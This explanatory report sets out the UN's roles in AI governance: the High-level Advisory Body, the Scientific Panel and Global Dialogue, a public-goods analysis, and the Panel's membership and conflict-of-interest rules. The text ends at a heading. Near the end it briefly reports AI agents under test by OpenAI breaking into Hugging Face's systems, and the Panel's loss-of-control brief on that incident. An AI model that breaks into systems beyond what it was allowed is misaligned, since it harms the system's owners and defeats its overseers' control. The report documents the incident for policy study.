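# The role of the UN in AI governance: scientific assessment, responsible diffusion and risk limits compared

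## What can the UN do about AI, and what has it set up?

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 member states, founded in 1945 to keep the peace and help governments with problems none of them can solve alone. Since 2021 its members, staff and agencies have taken up three roles in artificial intelligence (AI). The first is scientific assessment, in which experts review existing research and report what researchers know, dispute and do not yet know, without prescribing policy. The second is responsible diffusion, the spread of AI to more countries and users along with the skills, institutions and safeguards they need to use it well. This role includes giving governments with rival visions of AI a common forum. The third is seeking shared-interest risk limits, restrictions that rival states can each want for their own safety because the danger threatens all of them. The usual example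 of such a danger is a terrorist group getting AI help with a biological weapon.

What the UN can do in each role depends on which of its parts acts, because their powers differ a great deal.

### What each part of the UN can do

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on how states should behave are recommendations that governments can legally ignore. It has more power within the UN, where it approves the budget, creates bodies and appoints people to them. It can therefore set up a panel or a yearly meeting on AI by resolution, but a resolution banning some use of AI would only be a recommendation.

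Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Security Council can determine that something threatens international peace and order measures, such as sanctions, that every UN member state must carry out. Such a decision needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from the five permanent ones: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, can therefore each block a binding rule. The Council met on AI on 18 July 2023 (pictured in AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI*, 2025), but a meeting alone places no obligations on states.

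The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's staff. He can convene summits, appoint advisers, publish reports and put proposals to governments, but he cannot require governments to accept his proposals.

The specialised agencies around this core have their own member states, budgets and governing bodies. Two matter most for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards and runs a yearly summit called AI for Good. The UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) drafts ethical norms and helps governments apply them. Both also train officials. Their standards and norms are voluntary until a government writes them into law or a buyer requires them.

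No part of the UN has direct authority over companies. AI developers are subject to the laws of the countries where they operate, and the UN can bind them only through those countries' governments. The UN's *Global Digital Compact*, a 2024 agreement, reflects this limit. In it, governments "commit" to actions of their own but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights, be more open about their systems and publish reports that others can audit. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, told a November 2026 AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals. He said institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for this shift.

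### From ethical principles to two new bodies

UNESCO acted first, in November 2021, when its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO supports it with a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to find gaps in their preparation for AI.

On 26 October 2023, Secretary-General Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries, served in their personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024.

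Its best-known finding is that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the African group, had joined none of the seven AI initiatives outside the UN that the members examined. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. The initiatives included the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), a statement by ministers of the G7 group of large democracies, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The members chose the sample themselves and left out regional initiatives, so a country that had joined none may still discuss AI with its neighbours. Even so, the gap is too wide for the choice of sample to explain most of it.

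Besides this gap in representation, the Advisory Body found poor coordination between existing initiatives and few means of putting commitments into practice. It made seven recommendations, all for light institutions that would connect others. It also considered heavier functions, such as monitoring, verification (states checking that others are keeping an agreement) and enforcement, but did not recommend them for now, citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. It added that more acute risks could change this judgment.

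Days later, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Most of the Compact deals with internet access, data, online safety and human rights, and AI is the last of its five objectives. Under that objective, member states committed to two of the Advisory Body's ideas, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governance, and left the details for later negotiation.

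Settling those details took eleven months. The result was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which created two bodies:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, who serve in their personal capacity for three years and produce one summary report a year.
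- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. Its topics run from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights, open models and the gaps in skills and computing power between countries.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and each Dialogue ends with a summary by its two Co-Chairs. In 2027, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which is the closest either body comes to a negotiated outcome.

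The Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. The Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions if they disclose them. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. No state insisted on a vote, but some may not have supported the resolution. When Guterres later put forward the Panel's 40 members, the United States objected. Its representative said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to influence by authoritarian regimes, the Inquirer reported.

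### Why the new bodies leave out military AI

Resolution 79/325 covers only "the non-military domain", a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June 2025, the phrase described only the Compact. The third revision, of 24 June, applied it to the resolution itself. By 17 July the negotiators had extended it, in the fourth revision, to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue as well, and the Assembly adopted that wording.

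The last change matters most in practice. If the limit had applied only to the resolution, the Panel might have been free to assess military uses on its own initiative, and the final wording prevents this. The resolution doesn't define "military purposes", though, and a hospital, an army or a criminal gang can use the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). On an ordinary reading, the Panel may study how a terrorist could misuse a commercial chatbot, since the product is civilian and the terrorist belongs to no army, but not how an air force uses the same model to choose targets. Talks on autonomous weapons continue in a separate forum in Geneva.

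### What became of the seven recommendations

Two years after the Advisory Body reported, its recommendations had fared very differently.

1. The scientific panel exists, with a smaller output than the Advisory Body wanted. It had asked for an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports on new risks. The Assembly provided for the annual report, plus thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary.

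2. The policy dialogue exists too, but meets once a year where the Advisory Body had proposed twice. The proposal also included voluntary sharing of AI incidents that had overwhelmed national agencies. The Assembly left that off the Dialogue's list of topics. In Bridgetown Guterres was still asking for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

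3. The standards exchange was to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems. The Advisory Body had counted 117 AI-related standards from the main international standards organisations by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, with no agreed meaning for words as basic as "fairness" and "safety". In the Compact, governments only called on those organisations to collaborate. Neither the Compact nor resolution 79/325 set up an exchange.

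4. The capacity development network has taken shape. Capacity-building is help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Guterres put the UN-supported network at 27 centres in five regions, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. The Advisory Body wanted such centres to offer computing power and training data as well as expertise, and a count of centres is no measure of that.

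5. The global fund for AI remains a proposal. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in first pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

6. The global AI data framework would have set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI. Governments chose something broader and looser. In the Compact they asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental UN body, to form a working group on data governance in general. They encouraged it to report by the Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

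7. The AI office exists in a wider form. The Compact's signatories asked for a proposal to build an office on the staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* page lists both the Panel and the Dialogue under its work on AI governance.

Four of the seven exist in some form, one went to a working group with a broader subject, and the UN's agreements have not produced the fund or the standards exchange. Cost explains part of this. Governments readily approved bodies that meet, write and coordinate within existing budgets, but they have been slow to pay into a fund. Cost is a weaker explanation for the lack of a standards exchange, since a register would have been cheap.

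### Which parts of the UN perform each role

| Role | Who performs it | What they can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The Scientific Panel | A yearly report and thematic briefs |
| Responsible diffusion | The Global Dialogue, ITU, UNESCO and the network of 27 centres | Discussion, voluntary standards, training and advice |
| Shared-interest risk limits | No dedicated body; the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Secretary-General can each contribute | Orders that bind states (the Council), recommendations (the Assembly) and proposals (the Secretary-General) |

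The gap in the last row results from choices made in 2024 and 2025. The Advisory Body chose not to recommend an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and the Assembly gave the new bodies no power to negotiate restrictions. The Global Dialogue can discuss the safety of civilian systems, but states that want to agree on a limit must do so elsewhere.

Guterres tried to start such an effort in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, when he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He did not ask for a treaty. The summit aimed at common principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, drawing on AFP's reporting. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

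### Who will run this work from 2027

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so almost all of the year he asked for falls under his successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general. A recommendation needs nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). By 4 December, ten straw polls had not produced a recommendation, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the tenth with eleven votes of encouragement, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight, and one permanent member opposed her.

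Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter has no rule for what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a candidate. Some diplomats expect that one of the current under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker.

In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of the next Secretary-General critical. They are probably right about the AI work that depends on personal initiative. Guterres convened the Advisory Body, proposed the fund and co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, and no rule obliges a successor to do anything similar. Mediafax reported that Guterres said he will urge the next Secretary-General to give the control of AI special attention. A caretaker would have less standing to press governments for a framework or money.

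The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are better protected because they are based on an Assembly resolution and continue whoever holds the post. Lack of funding is a more immediate threat to them. In January 2026 President Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN bodies, as far as the law allows, according to VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế*. The Panel and the Dialogue depend on existing resources, so they have to compete with the Secretariat's other work for a strained budget.

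## When does a universal body add something to AI governance?

Nearly every state belongs to the UN, and no other forum that works on AI has such broad membership. But negotiations among 193 governments are slow and tend to produce only what the least willing will accept. Economists who study global public goods have a way to identify which problems justify these drawbacks.

A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country, including those that paid nothing for it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that parts of AI safety fit this description, because a company that makes its system safer pays the whole cost while everyone gets the protection. Everyone is therefore tempted to free-ride, or let others pay. A national government can overcome this by collecting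 taxes, but there is no world government to do the same. States therefore need their own reasons to contribute, and those reasons depend on the kind of good.

### Five kinds of problem

The economist Scott Barrett classified global public goods in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and again in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). According to a library record, the book's chapters cover single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate (or combined) efforts, mutual restraint and coordination. These categories overlap. Protecting the ozone layer, for instance, takes both combined effort and mutual restraint.

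A *single best effort* needs only one capable supplier. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with private American money, and the whole world used them. An AI example is a reliable method for checking that an advanced system is safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint research project to speed up such work, and describes the US and UK governments, AI laboratories and civil society groups as its likely leaders.

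According to Barrett, the country that gains most from a good has reason to pay for all of it if its own benefit exceeds the cost. If its benefit is smaller than the cost but the combined benefit to all countries is larger, several countries have to share the cost, though not necessarily all of them.

Single best efforts tend to neglect the problems of people who can't pay. Barrett's chapter quotes an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Safety tests in languages with few wealthy speakers could be neglected in the same way. A laboratory may also keep a discovery to itself. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better tools for understanding a model can help engineers build a more capable one. Governments may therefore not want rivals to have these tools.

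The result of a *combined effort* depends on the total contribution. Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example, and Anomaly (2009), who reviewed Barrett's book, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence to matter. A shared record of AI incidents would work similarly, since each report adds something and the record is still useful if some small countries send none. The absence of a large contributor matters more. Barrett judged that without the United States, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would barely affect the concentration of greenhouse gases.

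A *weakest-link* good depends on whoever contributes least. Health workers had to eliminate smallpox in every country, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread again. The AI example is keeping terrorists from getting a model that gives them real help with a biological weapon. Barrett treated defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good in 2006. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) extends the point to AI, arguing that countries with weak rules or little technical capacity can become unintended sources of misuse that spreads abroad, which leaves well-governed countries exposed.

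*Mutual restraint* means agreeing on what states will not do. Every state would prefer that all hold back rather than none, but each does best if only the others hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release would have this structure, because each government could fear that its rivals would cheat and pull ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a related warning that states with lighter rules might gain a competitive edge and set off a race to the bottom.

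Restraint at first needs only the states that are able to do the forbidden thing, and in frontier AI these are few. Others may have to join later so that companies can't escape the rules by moving. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with both stages:

- It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.
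- It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.
- From 1990 it paid developing countries the extra cost of complying.

Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than joining. In Barrett's terms, the treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

In a *coordination problem* each state wants to do what the others do, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the rule. An AI example is labelling AI-generated images in a format that software everywhere can read. A few large markets can start such a standard, and it becomes more useful as others adopt it. But a poor standard can persist even when everyone would gain from a change. Countries that will have to use a standard therefore have good reason to want a say before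 it becomes established.

Of the five types of problem, only weakest-link problems need nearly every state to take part from the start. Single best efforts need one state or a few, combined efforts need the large contributors, restraint needs the states capable of the act being restrained, and coordination needs enough users to make joining attractive.

Barrett's scheme is a way to work out who has to contribute to a goal, so it works only where states agree on the goal. He counts the protection of human rights as a global public good. Anomaly objects that people disagree about which practices violate rights, and that the concept of a global public good is useful only for outcomes everyone can recognise as a benefit. The objection applies to much of AI policy. All governments want to avoid an AI-assisted pandemic, but they disagree about how far the police should use facial recognition and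 what a chatbot may say about politics.

Blomquist and colleagues worry instead that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may feel less pressure to act. They also note that poorer countries may see uniform safety duties as an obstacle to their development, as many did in the climate negotiations.

### How much one weak link matters

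An example with invented numbers shows why weakest-link problems favour a universal body. Suppose twenty states must each guard a dangerous AI capability for a year. Nineteen have a 99.9% chance of preventing a leak, and the twentieth has a 90% chance. Assume that a leak in one state does not change the chance of a leak in another.

The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.999¹⁹ × 0.90, or about 88.3%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 11.7%.

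| What changes | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% |
| The nineteen strong states become perfect | 10% |
| The weak state improves from 90% to 99% | 2.9% |

Perfect security in nineteen countries achieves much less than ordinary competence in the twentieth.

Helping the weak state is the better choice however the leaks are connected. Without that help, the chance of at least one leak is between 10%, the weak state's own chance, and 11.9%, the sum of all twenty chances. Once the weak state reaches 99%, the chance is at most 2.9%.

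Two other assumptions matter more. One is that each state's reliability is fixed. Real thieves would try the weakest state first and move on to the next when its security improved. The other is the number of holders. If all 193 UN members had the capability and each guarded it with 99.9% reliability, the chance of at least one leak would be 17.6%, higher than in the original example even though no state is weak. Keeping the number of holders small can therefore reduce the risk as much as improving their security.

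This affects how far the example carries over to AI. A small number of companies in a few countries hold the most capable models, so the weakest link in guarding them may be the security of a company in a rich country. A universal body adds little to that security. This changes when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Safety then depends more on other barriers, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, which involve nearly every country.

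Strong states have a selfish reason to pay for improvements in weak ones, but they don't always do it. By the estimates in Barrett's chapter, smallpox eradication took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, and about a third of the outside money came from compulsory shares that the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, imposed by vote. A universal organisation made a practical difference there because it could make its members pay.

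In a weakest-link problem, a single holdout can undo everyone else's work. This is also the best argument for binding states without their consent. *From Contract to Status*, a comment on an article by the legal scholar Nico Krisch, considers the type of public good a useful guide to when this is justified. The Security Council did something similar in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors (people or groups not acting for any state).

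### Who else already does the work

The UN is one of many bodies that work on AI, and most of the others are smaller.

| Who | Who takes part | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, begun in 2023 | Seven large democracies and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| OECD | Mostly rich economies, and others that adopt its principles | AI principles, policy comparisons and company reports on the Hiroshima code |
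| AI summits in the UK (2023), South Korea (2024), France (2025) and India (February 2026) | Governments and companies, with researchers and civil society | Declarations and voluntary commitments |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten members | Shared methods for testing models |
| National and EU law | One jurisdiction each | Duties that bind companies |
| Company safety frameworks | Individual developers | Tests and safeguards that each company chooses |

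The government institutes have technical skills that are missing from diplomatic meetings. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. The UN's Scientific Panel has no mandate to test models, so the network is much better placed to do so. But the network does not include China, and Kenya is its only African member.

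Company safety frameworks operate closest to the technology. A developer names the capabilities that worry it, tests new models for them and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. But a company can rewrite its own framework, for example when a competitor gets ahead.

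Law doesn't have that weakness, but it applies only within its own jurisdiction unless the market there is large enough to influence companies elsewhere. The EU's market is large enough. Its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI drew almost 430 submissions in late 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Few other jurisdictions could expect that much attention from developers.

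Some smaller forums are trying to widen their membership. The Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, called in 2024 for more members from low- and middle-income countries. Government representatives and outside experts jointly chair its working groups. Southeast Asian governments have their own AI Safety Network, which Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo described in a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

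The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of 193 countries had joined none of the seven AI governance initiatives it sampled. These included 44 of the 54 countries in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none in the group of Western European and similar states. Of the other 75 countries, 44 had joined only one or two.

That count dates from 2024, and the later summits in Paris and Delhi may have improved representation a little. India and the African Union helped shape the Paris outcome, for example. Even so, ITU said in 2025 that over 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance. Their absence matters little for testing a frontier model, but much more for finding weak links or agreeing on standards that those countries will have to follow.

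### One central body or many overlapping ones

Few people want a single world regulator for AI, and even the Advisory Body did not propose one. The dispute is about how much of the governance work should be centralised.

People who favour a stronger centre object that small groups make rules for everyone else. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises "small cliques" that write exclusive standards, and treats them, like export controls and the separation of supply chains, as part of a trend towards fragmentation. A forum open to all states would include the countries these groups leave out, but membership would not guarantee them influence. Heather Baser, in another chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry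 out the results. Her finding is twenty years old, but AI expertise is probably at least as scarce in those countries as the kinds she had in mind. Without money for training, they may have little say even in a universal forum.

Another argument for a universal body is that separate rules leave gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists two problems that are harder to solve without strong international coordination: companies can relocate to avoid strict rules, and incompatible national standards can split markets or weaken safety measures. A few large markets could do much to solve the second problem by agreeing on compatible standards, since most developers would follow them to sell there. Relocation is harder to stop, because a company might need only one permissive country with enough computing power.

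The case for many bodies is mainly that they can act faster and are better suited to governing AI. The think tank Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited" and prefers diverse bodies that can respond quickly as risks emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for experiments in regulation and can involve long negotiations. The UN's record supports the last point, since member states spent eleven months on the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

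There is also some historical support for starting small. Blomquist and colleagues describe how safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began with national or local efforts and became international later. Barrett's theory offers a reason why small groups cooperate more easily. Members keep an agreement if they expect to be punished for breaking it, but to punish one defector, the others must give up some of the benefits of cooperation. The more countries there are, the more the others lose by punishing, so the threat becomes less believable.

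However, many small bodies don't replace a universal one. The seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample had many of the same members, and an eighth with similar membership would still have left out the other countries. Small states also have to pay to follow every forum, while powerful states can take an issue to whichever forum is likely to agree with them.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The 21 countries make up about a ninth of the UN's members. A group of that size could be enough to start an agreement, as it was for the Montreal Protocol, but only if it came to include the countries that do most of what the rules would restrict.

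On the evidence so far, small groups of countries are better at testing, research and first drafts of standards. A universal body is worth its delays when a country outside the group could undo the work, or when countries that had no part in writing the result need to accept it.

### Four questions to ask of each role

These arguments give four tests for the UN's work in scientific assessment, responsible diffusion and shared-interest risk limits.

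1. **Does it need nearly all states?** If one absent country can undo everyone else's work, the UN has an advantage that no small group can match. If a few capable countries are enough, the reason for including the rest is fairness. That can be a good reason, but it has to justify the delay by itself.

2. **Can one great power block it?** Outside the Security Council, where the permanent members have their veto, a great power can stay away or withhold money and information, which may be just as effective. The United States and China matter most here, and they were drifting further apart on AI by mid-2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

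3. **Does someone else already do it better?** The fair comparison is with an existing body, including its gaps in membership. The UN's added value is whatever would be missing if it stopped, so a UN programme can be well run and still add little.

4. **Could we tell whether it worked?** Governments long tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, and nobody could monitor it. In the 1970s they required separate tanks for ballast water instead. Inspectors could check for those, and Barrett's chapter describes compliance as perfect. Counts of meetings, reports and pledges are easy to collect for AI too, but a changed law or a measured gain in skills is better evidence. Prevention is the hardest to judge. In the example of the twenty states, the chance of a year without any leak was 88% before anyone improved anything, so one quiet year would prove very little.

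## How does the UN's scientific panel on AI work?

A small group of experts could review the research on AI without help from 193 governments, so scientific assessment may not need the UN. The best case for a UN panel is that governments that distrust one another might accept its findings as a common starting point. Whether governments do so will depend partly on who chooses the experts, who pays for the work and who can change the text.

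### How the UN chose the members

Applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each of the 40 seats. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates independently.

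Guterres then drew up the list. The UN General Assembly had told him to look for expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He had to consider governments' nominations, but they did not bind him. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and no UN employee could serve. He announced his 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

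The list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Fifteen of the 40 come from Western Europe and the states the UN groups with it, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, though this group makes up less than a sixth of the UN's membership. Ten members come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The result is a compromise between treating regions equally and drawing members from the places where most AI researchers have trained and worked.

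The General Assembly voted on all 40 names together, and only because the United States requested a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2 (the United States and Paraguay against), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, because the Ukrainian representative believed the nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the whole list.

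Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, so the Assembly's review of the Panel will fall about halfway through their term. Two Americans serve despite their government's opposing vote, since members don't represent their countries.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. One Co-Chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members can also elect up to three Vice-Chairs and set up working groups.

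### Conflicts of interest

Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. The final resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgment, both at nomination and throughout their terms. The June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only "encouraged" candidates to disclose them.

However, the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* *Independence*, criticised the Panel's first report for including no declarations from individual members. They describe three ways in which other bodies handle the problem:

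- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues recommend publication for the AI Panel and a committee that can tell members to step aside. Dignum is a former member of the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

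These rules matter because some members work for companies whose products the Panel assesses. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft lab. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. Before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

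Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed, and that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Public declarations would have let readers check the allegation, though the ties, even if real, would not prove that a donor changed a finding.

### What "broad consensus" means

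The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes itself as a "broad consensus" of the Panel's members, with no member expected to endorse every point. Ressa instead told reporters that the Panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Agreement among the Panel's 40 members is easier to establish than agreement among scientists in general, but it is weaker evidence for a finding.

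Neither version sets a threshold, so broad consensus might be compatible with two dissenters among the 40 members, or with ten. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom's representative urged them to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method in July. They also argued that a body set up to record scientific disagreement as well as agreement should have shown where its members differed.

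They have a point, because the members do seem to disagree about how far to look ahead. At an event in New York in September, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI's risks and what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. A strict consensus rule would exclude most of those extrapolations. That protects the Panel from accusations of alarmism, but it is awkward for a body that the United Nations FAQ calls an "early-warning system", because the first evidence of a new danger rarely convinces everyone. The Panel could meet both aims by reporting such evidence, stating how confident it is, and explaining who disagrees and why.

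### What the Panel may say about policy

The Panel works under the formula "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is familiar from the IPCC. It may describe governments' options, report how well each has worked and explain their likely consequences. It may also make conditional statements. For example, if the evidence supported it, the Panel could write that governments that want to catch dangerous capabilities before release should not rely on developers' tests alone. Governments would still choose the goal. The Panel may not tell all states to ban a type of model or sign a treaty, since that would mean deciding for them how to weigh safety against growth, cost or national control.

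The rule is hard to apply in practice. In its first report, the Panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, which probably stays within the rule. It also wrote that "more sustained processes are needed" than the existing summits and conferences, which comes close to a recommendation. The National's journalist read the report as urging governments to cooperate more and invest in expertise. No outside body checks whether the Panel has kept to the rule, so its members must judge this themselves.

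Excluding military AI creates another difficult boundary. The Panel covers terrorists' use of AI for chemical or biological weapons, and lists it among the questions on which evidence is still poor. But it considers the same dangers outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern" the military domain. Research on how AI changes the skills needed to make a pathogen applies to both terrorist and military use, so the Panel may have to leave out relevant evidence because it also concerns the military.

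### Annual reports and thematic briefs

The Panel had about three months after its first meeting to write its first report, and held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person during that time. It published the report, labelled preliminary, on 1 July 2026, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Wider consultation with outside experts is to follow. The Co-Chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

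In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance tools as possible topics for its thematic briefs. Its first brief instead dealt with a more urgent subject, an incident ending in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel released its assessment on 21 September as an advance version without final editing, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

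Two months is fast for an international scientific body. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so readers should give them less weight when the evidence is new or disputed.

### The secretariat and the donors

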